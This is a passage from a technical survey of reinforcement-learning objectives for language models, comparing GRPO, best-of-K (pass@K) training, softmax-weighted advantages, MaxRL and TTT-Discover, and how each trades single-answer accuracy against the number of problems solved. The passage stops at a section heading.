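GRPO gives five times as much weight to a prompt the model solves 1% of the time as to one it solves half the time. The ratio is 119 for the exact best-of-8 gradient and 28 for Chen and colleagues' method. That method's credits point in the same direction as MaxPO's on each prompt, but dividing by the standard deviation makes it weight prompts differently. All four functions increase with p, so they have the same optimum on a single prompt. Their optima differ when the model can't solve every prompt and improving on one lowers accuracy on another.

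The developers of the reasoning model Kimi 1.5 sampled training prompts in proportion to their share of wrong answers, so that hard prompts came up more often. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying GRPO's advantages by the same share has an equivalent effect. That share is 1 − p, which differs from the best-of-2 weight, 2(1 − p), only by a constant factor, so Kimi's sampling rule amounts to GRPO with a best-of-2 weighting.

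Chen and colleagues worried that set-based advantages leave no signal on easier prompts, so they also proposed a mixture that weights the set-based advantage by the share of right answers and GRPO's ordinary advantage by the share of wrong answers. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that with 16 answers and K of 6 or more, this mixture is almost identical to multiplying GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong answers. The set-based part is close to zero when its weight is large, so the choice of K hardly matters.

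One can also start from a function F and derive the advantages. Thrampoulidis and colleagues add a bonus for uncertainty about success to GRPO's objective, using the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. With a small bonus, the best value of p is still 1. They say this holds up to a weight of roughly 1.5, but a direct calculation puts the limit at about 1.85. Above that, the best p drops to about 0.79, so the model would maximize the objective by getting about a fifth of its attempts wrong, even on prompts it could always solve.

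The equivalence is less exact for the batch sizes used in practice. With 16 answers, four of them right, and K = 8, the large-batch formula gives (1 − 0.25)^7, or 0.133, as the chance that the other seven answers all fail. The unbiased estimate, which leaves out the candidate being scored, is 0.123 for a right answer and 0.051 for a wrong one. Right and wrong answers therefore have different multipliers, so no single function of the observed success rate reproduces both.

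## Softmax-weighted scores and softmax-weighted training

Several smoother rules lie between the mean of a set's rewards and their maximum, and they all use the exponentials exp(r_i/τ). Two of them score a whole set:

softmax-weighted average: S = w_1r_1 + … + w_Kr_K

log-mean-exp score: L = τ log{[exp(r_1/τ) + … + exp(r_K/τ)]/K}

Here w_i is the softmax weight of candidate i. A third method trains each candidate with an advantage of Kw_i − 1, without scoring the set. "Softmax" can refer to any of these three methods, but they create different incentives.

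L and S both approach the mean at high temperatures and the maximum at low ones, but L is lower in between. For programs A to D, L = 0.62 and S = 0.73 at τ = 0.5, while L = 0.86 and S = 0.99 at τ = 0.1. In the reinforcement learning literature, S and L are also called the "Boltzmann operator" and "mellowmax", respectively.

L equals S minus a penalty for uneven weights. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the softmax weights are from equal weights. For the four programs at τ = 0.5, the divergence is 0.23 and the penalty is 0.11. As Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoftmaxGRPO*, the softmax weights maximise the weighted average minus this penalty, so L is the highest value any weighting can reach. If one reward rises, keeping the old weights would give at least the old value, so L can't fall. S uses the same weights but leaves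 out the penalty, and has no such guarantee.

### When a better answer lowers the score

The derivative of S with respect to reward r_i is

w_i[1 + (r_i − S)/τ].

This derivative is negative for any candidate whose reward is more than τ below S. Improving such a candidate adds to S directly, but it also shifts weight away from better candidates, which lowers S by more. The derivative of L is w_i, which is always positive.

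With two candidates, τ = 0.2, and rewards of 1 and 0, S is 0.993. If the second candidate's reward rises from 0 to 0.5, S falls to 0.962, while L rises from 0.863 to 0.877. S is lowest, at 0.944, when the second reward is about 0.74. The same problem occurs with the four programs at τ = 0.1, where S would fall from 0.992 to 0.985 if program C passed a seventh test.

Abstentions make the problem worse. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer, a right answer paired with a wrong one gets S = 0.93 at τ = 1, but a right answer paired with an abstention gets only 0.73. The large penalty reduces the wrong answer's weight to about 2%, whereas the abstention keeps 27%. L ranks the pairs correctly, giving 0.33 to the pair with the wrong answer and 0.62 to the pair with the abstention.

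The effect can change what a sampler should learn. Suppose each of two draws earns 1 with probability p, and the sampler can make its misses earn either 0 or 0.5. With τ = 0.2, misses that earn 0 give a higher expected S whenever p is above about 0.89. Misses that earn 0.5 raise S only when both draws miss, which is rare when p is that high, and they lower S when exactly one draw misses. This can't happen if all rewards are 0 or 1, because turning a wrong answer into a right one always raises S. None of the training methods below uses S as its score.

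### Softmax weights as advantages

Hernandez and colleagues' method, SoftmaxGRPO, replaces GRPO's advantages with Mw_i − 1, where M is the number of answers in the group. The table compares these advantages with each answer's reward minus the group's mean reward.

| Program | Reward minus mean | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | −0.37 | −0.64 | −1.00 |
| B | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.47 | −1.00 |
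| C | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.93 |
| D | +0.50 | +0.55 | +1.15 | +2.92 |

At a high temperature, the advantages approach (r_i − mean)/τ, which amounts to ordinary training with smaller steps. As the temperature falls, program C loses its positive credit, much as it does under best-of-K training.

With rewards of 0 or 1, the method amounts to a weight on each prompt, as best-of-K training does. Let p be the chance that a draw is right and let c = exp(1/τ). In a large group, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

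(c − 1)/[1 + p(c − 1)],

and this difference is the weight on the prompt. In a group of M answers the weight can't exceed M − 1, because no candidate can have more than the whole of the softmax weight. The table shows the difference this makes for groups of eight.

| Chance of success p | τ = 1, large group | τ = 1, eight answers | τ = 0.1, large group | τ = 0.1, eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
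| 0.01 | 1.69 | 1.23 | 99.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At τ = 1 the method is close to ordinary training, which gives every prompt the same weight. At τ = 0.1 it strongly favours hard prompts. Its weight keeps falling as p increases, whereas GRPO's rises again on prompts that the model nearly always solves. But at τ = 0.1 the method's weight stays above 1 even on easy prompts, where the best-of-8 weight is practically zero.

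### The low-temperature limit is not pass@K

Training on S or L becomes best-of-K training as the temperature falls, but softmax advantages approach a different limit. In a group of M answers with j right, the advantage approaches M/j − 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong answer. With two right answers out of four, these limits are +1 and −1, even though removing either right answer would leave the maximum unchanged.

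These are the advantages of MaxRL, a method from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). In its basic form, MaxRL draws N answers, finds the weight change that would make each one more probable, and averages these changes over the right answers only. If at least one answer is right, this average is ∇p/p in expectation. If none is right, there is no step. The weight on a prompt is therefore

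[1 − (1 − p)^N]/p = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(N−1).

Each term on the right is a pass@k weight, k(1 − p)^(k−1), divided by k. So MaxRL maximises pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@N/N, a mixture in which larger sets count for less. As N grows, the weight approaches 1/p and the objective becomes the logarithm of p, up to a constant. Maximising that logarithm is called maximum likelihood, and it is the usual way to train a classifier on labelled examples.

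In practice, to reduce noise, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract the average change over all N answers, and they skip groups with no right answer. Skipping these groups loses a small useful push away from the wrong answers, so the sum has one fewer term. SoftmaxGRPO has the same low-temperature limit, with M − 1 terms. *RL2ML* (2026) keeps this exact match between the number of samples and the objective in a wider family of objectives that lie between ordinary training and maximum likelihood.

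More samples therefore also change the training objective under MaxRL, whereas under ordinary training they only make the gradient less noisy.

### Matching probabilities instead of equalising them

The two limits imply different ways to hedge when the right answer is hidden. Suppose the trainer scores each group against one possible target at a time. Under maximum likelihood, the sampler maximises p_1 log q_1 + p_2 log q_2 + …, where p_i is the probability that answer i is right and q_i is its share of the draws. Increasing q_i raises this sum at the rate p_i/q_i. The sum is largest when these rates are equal, which happens when each answer's share of the draws matches its probability of being right.

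In the 0.75 / 0.25 case, MaxRL with up to three terms should always give the likelier answer. With four terms it should do so 89% of the time, and with sixteen 75% of the time. The optimal sampler for best-of-4 gives that answer 59% of the time, and the optimal sampler for best-of-16 only 52%. So MaxRL hedges less, and its shares settle at the true probabilities instead of becoming equal. A single answer from the sixteen-term sampler is right about 62% of the time, compared with 51% for the best-of-16 sampler.

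Softmax advantages with a large group also lead to hedging, but only below a certain temperature. The less likely answer gets a share of the draws when exp(1/τ) exceeds the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. That ratio is 3 here, so τ must be below 0.91. At τ = 0.5, the more likely answer should get 83% of the draws.

### Three reward levels and no single score

With rewards of 0 or 1, every SoftmaxGRPO update follows the slope of some function of p. Hernandez and colleagues prove that this generally fails once there are three reward levels and a finite group. Their counterexample uses groups of two and reward levels whose exponentials are 1, 2 and 4, which corresponds to rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 at τ = 0.72.

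Let p_1 and p_2 be the probabilities of the lowest and the middle reward. If the updates followed the slope of a score, that score would change at the rate −0.6 − p_2/15 when probability moved from the top reward to the lowest, and at the rate −1/3 + p_1/15 when it moved from the top reward to the middle one.

A sampler that always earns 1 can be changed in two steps into one that earns 0 or 0.5 equally often. If half the probability moves to 0 first and the other half then moves to 0.5, the changes implied by the updates add up to −0.45. In the opposite order, they add up to −0.483. A score's total change depends only on the starting and ending samplers, so the updates don't follow the slope of any score.

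This does little harm on a single prompt, because a higher reward always gets more credit and the best answer is still the optimum. It matters more when prompts share parameters, because an update is not guaranteed to improve any overall quantity.

The problem disappears as the group grows, and the updates then follow the gradient of log E[exp(r/τ)], which is Jiang and colleagues' exponential utility divided by τ. For normally distributed rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that utility equals μ + σ²/(2τ). Best-of-K scoring instead adds a fixed multiple of σ to μ, so it rewards a small spread relatively more.

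### Results for MaxRL

Image classification allows a direct check on MaxRL because the exact maximum-likelihood gradient can be computed. Tajwar and colleagues trained a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a reward of 1 for the right label. Ordinary policy gradients made almost no progress from a low initial success rate, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL came close to exact maximum likelihood.

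In a second experiment, they trained a transformer with about three million parameters on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat ordinary training with 128, and with 16 samples it beat GRPO with 128. Both results held for every number of attempts they tested.

On a small, fixed set of school maths problems, MaxRL improved more slowly at first than GRPO and ordinary training. Those two methods reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30. MaxRL also kept much more of its pass@K performance than they did.

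Finally, they trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's single-answer accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. When a perfect checker picked out the right answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate. The "20×" in the paper's abstract comes from the upper figure.

### Results for SoftmaxGRPO

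Hernandez and colleagues compared SoftmaxGRPO with GRPO on school maths problems (GSM8K), a game of combining four numbers to make 24 (Countdown), and harder maths (DeepMath). Some runs rewarded a correct final answer, and others rewarded only the text's similarity to a reference answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GRPO first.

| Model and reward | GSM8K | Countdown | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|
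| 1.5 billion parameters, correctness | 73.5 / 75.8 | 57.7 / 58.1 | 50.9 / 51.8 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, similarity | 64.0 / 71.0 | 45.1 / 48.4 | 38.5 / 39.7 |
| 3 billion parameters, correctness | 80.2 / 82.3 | 50.9 / 60.4 | – |

SoftmaxGRPO beats GRPO in every comparison, but some of the margins are too small to mean much. For the smaller model on GSM8K and Countdown with the correctness reward, Hernandez and colleagues report the best of 14 combinations of temperature and group size. GRPO has no temperature to tune, so a lead of 0.4 points on Countdown is not evidence that SoftmaxGRPO is better. The large lead for the bigger model on Countdown is partly due to GRPO doing worse with that model than with the smaller one.

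The gains from the similarity reward are more interesting, because that reward is graded and much less reliable. They were largest in poetry, where a language-model judge scored SoftmaxGRPO's poems 68.0 out of 100 and GRPO's 54.6. A second judge gave SoftmaxGRPO's poems only 59.2, though the two judges ranked the methods in mostly the same order. A single human rater scored 30 poems, and those scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the first judge's.

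Gradient measurements only partly support the account of prompt weights. On GSM8K, prompts that the model solved at least 90% of the time contributed 36.4% of the total gradient under GRPO and 10.0% under SoftmaxGRPO. However, the share from prompts with success rates between 70% and 90% was larger under SoftmaxGRPO, so the combined share above 70% fell only from 50.9% to 46.9%. The share from prompts with success rates below 50% changed more clearly, rising from 9.0% to 41.2%.

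With groups of eight, accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 75.0% and 75.8% for temperatures τ from 0.1 to 0.5, then dropped to 61.1% at τ = 1 and 52.5% at τ = 10. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the drop to flatter weights and a weaker training signal. The weaker signal is probably the main cause. On a prompt the model solves half the time, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by about 2 at τ = 0.1 but only about 0.09 at τ = 10, while the penalty for drifting from the original model stays the same.

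### Escaping a good answer to find a better one

Jiang and colleagues' RS-GRPO, published almost a year before SoftmaxGRPO, uses nearly the same advantages. When β = 1/τ, RS-GRPO's advantages are roughly SoftmaxGRPO's multiplied by τ, so the signal doesn't vanish at high temperatures.

Their argument for strong weighting concerns samplers that start out giving a fairly good answer most of the time. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the sampler gives them with probabilities of 1%, 90% and 9%. The mean reward is 0.55, so the second answer is slightly better than average. The sampler gives it so often that this small advantage makes its probability grow faster than the best answer's. The table shows the relative change in the best answer's probability after one small step, scaled to a learning rate of 1.

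| β | 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the best answer's probability | −3.2% | −1.2% | +0.3% | +8.7% | +1.8% |

Jiang and colleagues prove in general that ordinary training (β = 0) can make the best answer rarer, while strong enough weighting can make it more common. They also prove that raising β past some point slows learning again, because the factor 1/β shrinks the step. In their simulation with 100 options, the sampler started near an option worth 0.6. It got stuck there when β was below 4 and found the option worth 1.0 when β was 4 or more.

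This calculation averages over all possible draws. A real group of 16 would contain the best answer only 15% of the time, and no weighting can reinforce an answer that the sampler hasn't drawn.

On six maths benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with RS-GRPO averaged 28.6% with one attempt and 48.3% with 32, compared with 26.6% and 45.3% for GRPO. With a smaller model, the one-attempt score was unchanged and the 32-attempt score rose from 37.5% to 42.0%. On the larger model, Chen and colleagues' best-of-K method did better than RS-GRPO with 32 attempts (49.8%) but worse with one (26.3%). This is consistent with best-of-K training putting much less weight on easy prompts.

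RS-GRPO did better than GRPO on hard problems but slightly worse on easy ones. Jiang and colleagues found that 8% of problems were sometimes solved by RS-GRPO but never by GRPO, and the reverse was true for 3%. RS-GRPO also occasionally failed on problems that GRPO always solved. For two of the five models, RS-GRPO did not beat the untrained model when both had many attempts.

### Training on one problem to find one solution

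The case for exponential weighting is strongest when only the best result matters. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a single research problem, keep the best solution it produces and discard the model. Their method, TTT-Discover, maximises log E[exp(βR)], where R is a graded reward such as the inverse of a program's running time. The model usually starts from one of its earlier solutions. A selection rule scores each of these by the best result that has come from it, with a bonus for solutions the model has rarely started from.

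A fixed β is hard to choose because the spread of rewards changes during training. According to Hernandez and colleagues, when a large group's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the weights are about as concentrated as if the group had shrunk to a fraction exp(−σ²/τ²) of its size. That fraction is 37% when τ equals σ, but only about 0.01% when τ is a third of σ, in which case a single answer dominates the update.

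TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group, raising it until the KL divergence between the softmax weights and equal weights reaches log 2, or 0.69. Equal weights on half the group and zero on the rest would produce the same divergence. For programs A to D, this rule gives β = 4.1 and a weight of 78% for program D. If the rewards were 0.91, 0.93, 0.96 and 1.0, with gaps a tenth as large, β would be 41 and the weights would be the same. With a fixed β of 2, these closer rewards would all get weights close to 25%, and the model would learn little from the differences.

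Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested each part of the method on a contest to write fast GPU code. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training | Starting point | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Mean reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| None | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
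| Exponential, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Mean reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| None (best of 25,600 samples) | From scratch | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the biggest difference. Without it, no form of training improved much on drawing 25,600 samples and keeping the best. With reuse, training on the mean cut the running time by 4%, the fixed exponential objective by 28%, and the adaptive one by 42%. This is the clearest comparison of training objectives in the discovery experiments, but it covers only one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

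TTT-Discover set several records at the time, using an open model with 120 billion parameters at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It lowered the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question in number theory, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The best of 25,600 samples from the model before TTT-Discover trained it also beat the old record, at 0.380906, so training accounts for only part of the improvement.

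On another type of graphics processor, its code ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,532 for the best human entry, although training used no speed measurements from that hardware. Its programs would also have come first in two past programming contests, one of them by only 65 points in 567,000. It set no record on a second inequality or in a second code-speed contest, and only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square.

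### When strong weighting narrows the search too soon

Exponential weighting favours whatever has already earned a high reward. It gives no bonus to an approach that looks poor now but might improve, and the weights don't account for how little evidence there is about it.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, study when this matters. The learner in their bandit problem picks options using softmax weights on each option's average result so far, with a temperature τ that falls over time. With few options, the learner may never recover from early bad luck if the temperature falls fast enough. For example, suppose an option with a 60% success rate fails on its first try, while another option's average settles at its true rate of 50%. The learner then picks the better option in only 0.7% of rounds at τ = 0.1, and in 0.005% at τ = 0.05.

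With many options, the same rule can work well. Overman and Bayati prove that with roughly √T options, if enough of them are close to perfect, total regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T. When the learner neglects one good option, it usually ends up with another. They suggest by analogy, without proving it for language models, that reward weighting works when the original model already has a reasonable chance of producing a right answer. By the same analogy, it should be least reliable on research problems with few good approaches, which are the problems TTT-Discover is for.

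Two later papers add an incentive to explore. One of them, *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026), attaches five small sets of trainable weights to one model, creating five versions of it. It gives extra credit to answers containing words on which the versions disagree, and adds a term to the objective that keeps the versions from becoming alike. In runs with an eight-billion-parameter model, 82–93% of TTT-Discover's correct programs used a single type of method by the end. The new system still used at least three types on every problem, and it found a better solution than TTT-Discover on three problems out of four.

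Expected reward does not depend on variance, and TTT-Discover's objective rewards variance, so Riaz and colleagues can't be right that the narrowing comes from an expected-reward objective that penalises it. The evidence for their remedy is also weak. Each result comes from one run of only 384 samples, and they describe the baseline as having one set of weights in one place and five in another. On one inequality, their best value was 0.856, far below the 0.947 that the original TTT-Discover reached with a model of the same size and 25,600 samples.

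*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the more plausible explanation that strong weighting can leave a promising approach with too few samples before it has had time to improve. The method trains a small network to predict how the language model's internal state will change from one word to the next. When the model picks a word other than its most probable one, the step gets a bonus if the prediction error is larger than usual and a deduction if it is smaller.

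They tested this with the full budget of 25,600 samples, three runs per setting and models of 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters. On five of the six mathematical problems, the average result beat TTT-Discover's at every model size, and on the sixth, circle packing, the two methods tied. Most gains were small. On the minimum overlap problem, for example, the largest model improved from 0.380918 to 0.380880. The exception was a problem about constructing matrices, where the same model improved from 0.785 to 0.928.

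The gains are unlikely to be just luck, because the 15 comparisons agree, but Feng and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied. They also chose the bonus size for each of these five problems from a test on the same problem. In these tests, the largest bonus gave worse results than no bonus on some problems. The measure of variety compares programs by length, number of lines and characters used, so it doesn't show whether the model tried different mathematical ideas.

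## What training on best-of-K scores has done to accuracy and diversity

Reinforcement learning on single answers can make a language model more accurate on its first try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in hundreds of tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on problems whose answers a program can check. The trained models solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but the original models solved more when given many, such as 256 (pass@256). Best-of-K training is one proposed remedy.

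### More accurate, but on fewer problems

Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%, because all 256 attempts at the second problem will now usually fail. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces this kind of drop to problems like the second one, which the original model solves only occasionally.

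According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), it "remains debated" whether such training teaches a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) takes the second view. It reports that training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B, an open model, by 2.1 percentage points and its scores from pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

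Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, take the opposite view for models that use tools. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer questions using a search tool, then tested the original and trained models on 100 questions in which the second search depends on what the first one finds. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. If each of the six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of new abilities. On 100 maths problems, which were not part of the training, both models solved 84, with the trained model gaining three problems and losing three.

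The comparison with imitation is stronger. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved only 73 of the 100. The model trained by reinforcement solved nine questions that the copy missed and missed only one that the copy solved.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable curriculum can help a model solve new problems with the same number of attempts. This is hard to do with ordinary training because the model gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves.

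Part of the disagreement is about what "solvable" means. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the problems it can solve with unlimited attempts. Because a model that samples at random gives almost every answer some probability, almost every problem is already solvable by that definition. In practice, researchers count successes within a fixed number of attempts, and a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails 64 attempts in a row 53% of the time.

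### Raising K on maths, code and puzzles

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B with several values of K, always drawing 16 answers per prompt. The table shows their results in percent for K = 1 (ordinary training) and K = 8. MATH consists of competition problems, and ARC-AGI-1 of abstract pattern puzzles, from which they used an easy subset.

| Model and task | pass@1, K = 1 | pass@1, K = 8 | pass@16, K = 1 | pass@16, K = 8 |
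|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On maths and coding, training with K = 8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points. With three runs per setting, the drop in Gemma's pass@1 on MATH is only about twice its standard error, but pass@1 fell in all four comparisons. An entropy bonus raised pass@16 less for each point of pass@1 lost. It lowered Gemma's pass@1 on MATH by 1.4 points and raised pass@16 by about the same amount, even though Walder and Karkhanis chose the bonus's strength separately for each model and task.

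In one experiment, lowering K during training avoided the loss of accuracy. Walder and Karkhanis trained with K = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to K = 1. The resulting model had about the same pass@1 as one trained with K = 1 throughout and did better at every larger number of attempts they measured.

On ARC-AGI-1, where ordinary training had stalled, K = 8 raised pass@1 as well. Over all of training, Gemma found a solution to only 12% of the training puzzles with K = 1, compared with 84% with K = 8. The larger K may not fully explain this difference, because wrong answers could get negative credit with K = 1 but not with K = 8. Gradient noise also mattered. With K = 16, equal to the number of answers, Gemma's pass@16 reached only 10.2%.

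Takashiro and colleagues trained with K = 2 and tested with up to 256 attempts on five maths benchmarks. Compared with Walder and Karkhanis's estimator, their centred version raised the average success rate with 256 attempts by 2.4% for a three-billion-parameter Llama model and by 5.2% for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen maths model. Both methods train on the best of two, so these figures measure the benefit of centring the credits. GRPO remained competitive when the models had very few attempts.

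### When single-answer accuracy did not fall

Chen and colleagues report that their version of best-of-K training improves pass@K without lowering pass@1. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@K, in percent. The first two rows are for logic and arithmetic puzzles, and the third is for questions with images.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary | Best-of-K | Best-of-K, then ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
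| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small | 62.9 / 76.4 | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

Pass@1 did not fall below its starting point for any of the three models, but for two of them it was 0.7 points lower than after ordinary training. Only the smallest model improved by a large amount. It also did better on a reasoning benchmark it was not trained on, scoring 47.7%, compared with 37.7% after ordinary training.

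All three models reached their best pass@1 when ordinary training followed best-of-K training, which agrees with Walder and Karkhanis's result from lowering K. But some of the gain may come from the extra training steps in the second stage. In that stage, the smallest model's accuracy on cryptography puzzles rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% on the same puzzles with ordinary training alone.

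Across both sets of experiments, best-of-K training achieved a higher pass@1 than ordinary training in the three comparisons where ordinary training scored below 20%, and a lower pass@1 in the six where it scored above 20%. This is plausible because best-of-8 training gives more weight than ordinary training only to prompts that the model solves less than about 26% of the time. It gives almost no weight to a prompt that the model solves 60% of the time, whereas ordinary training might raise that rate to 90%.

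Neglecting easier prompts is therefore enough to explain why best-of-K training produces a lower pass@1 than ordinary training, but it can't explain why pass@1 would drop below where it started.

### How progress on hard prompts can damage easy ones

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, by Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, gives a reason for such a drop. Two prompts interfere negatively if a small parameter update that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other, which can happen because the same parameters produce the answers to both.

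Let p(x) be the chance of success on prompt x, and let w(x) = K(1 − p(x))^(K−1) be its weight under best-of-K training. Define the prompt's agreement score as the dot product

a(x) = ∇p(x) · ∇pass@1,

where ∇pass@1 is the average of ∇p(x) over all prompts. The score is positive if a small step that helps this prompt also raises average accuracy. Averaging w(x)a(x) over the prompts gives

∇pass@K · ∇pass@1 = E[w] × |∇pass@1|² + cov(w, a).

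The first term on the right can't be negative, so the two gradients conflict only if the covariance is below −E[w] × |∇pass@1|². This requires the heavily weighted prompts to have low or negative agreement scores. When the gradients conflict, a small enough step along the best-of-K gradient raises pass@K and lowers pass@1.

The paper's toy example has two prompts that look almost the same to the model but need opposite answers. The model solves the easy one 86% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. With K = 10, the hard prompt's weight is 3.88 and the easy prompt's is about 0.0000002. The agreement score is about −0.0013 for the hard prompt and +0.0020 for the easy one, so the plain average is positive but the weighted average is negative. One large step along the pass@10 gradient raises the success rate on the hard prompt to about 21% and lowers it on the easy prompt to about 72%.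 Pass@10 rises from 0.83 to 0.95, while pass@1 drops from 0.48 to 0.46.

Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that their condition for this conflict describes a single point in training and that pass@1 may recover later. In the example, the model's two parameters are enough to answer both prompts correctly once it has learned to rely on the small difference between them.

A larger K makes a conflict more likely if the interfering prompts are the hard ones. Each additional draw multiplies the weight of a prompt with a 10% success rate by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 relative to the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate. With enough draws, even a few hard prompts determine the direction of the step.

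Barakat and colleagues looked for this in real models by first measuring gradients on problems from MATH. For an eight-billion-parameter model, they kept 464 problems it solved more than 85% of the time and 86 it solved less than 10% of the time. The hard problems mostly had negative agreement scores, and the pass@K gradient pointed against the pass@1 gradient. A seven-billion-parameter model gave the same result with 627 easy problems and only 29 hard ones. These were deliberate stress tests that exaggerated the contrast by leaving out all problems of medium difficulty. The measurements covered only the last hidden layer of each model.

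The training experiment is more convincing. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps each and tested it on 500 other problems. The cosine in the table is 1 if the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Training step | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1 | 83.8 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8 | 84.5 | −0.07 |
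| 250 | 69.2 | 85.0 | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5 | 85.0 | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7 | 85.5 | −0.25 |

Here pass@1 fell 2.4 points below its starting value, with a margin of error of about half a point, so neglect of easy prompts doesn't fully explain the drop. The experiment has no matching run of ordinary training to show whether pass@1 could have risen under the same settings. It also covers only one small model and one value of K. Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the largest weights or reducing the weight of prompts that interfere, but haven't tested either.

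### Problems the model never solves

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tried best-of-K training on much harder maths problems, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. Raising K lowered both the average reward during training and the share of problems solved within eight attempts.

Walder and Karkhanis called their method essential for hard problems, but "hard" means different things in the two papers. At a success rate of 0.5%, a batch of 16 answers contains a right one 8% of the time, and best-of-K training then gives that answer a large weight. At 0.01%, only about one batch in 600 contains a right answer. The other batches contain only wrong answers, which all earn the same reward, so training has no basis for favoring one over another.

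Qu and colleagues also blame the way best-of-K training shares credit with wrong answers, which they say shrinks the gap in credit between right and wrong answers. Whether the gap shrinks depends on the estimator. With one right answer out of eight and K = 4, a wrong answer gets 3/7 of the right answer's credit if the trainer uses average set scores. But the full formula also multiplies every credit by K, which makes the gap 2.3 times as large as in ordinary training, so the gap shrinks only if the trainer drops that factor. If the trainer uses expected improvement as the credit, wrong answers get none.

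Adding easier problems did not help either. When Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time, progress on the hard ones levelled off sooner than when they trained on the hard ones alone. Training on easy problems can therefore also interfere with learning hard ones. Their method gives the model the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem, so that it succeeds often enough to learn. The model then also got better at the same problems without the hint.

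### Should pass@K be only a diagnostic?

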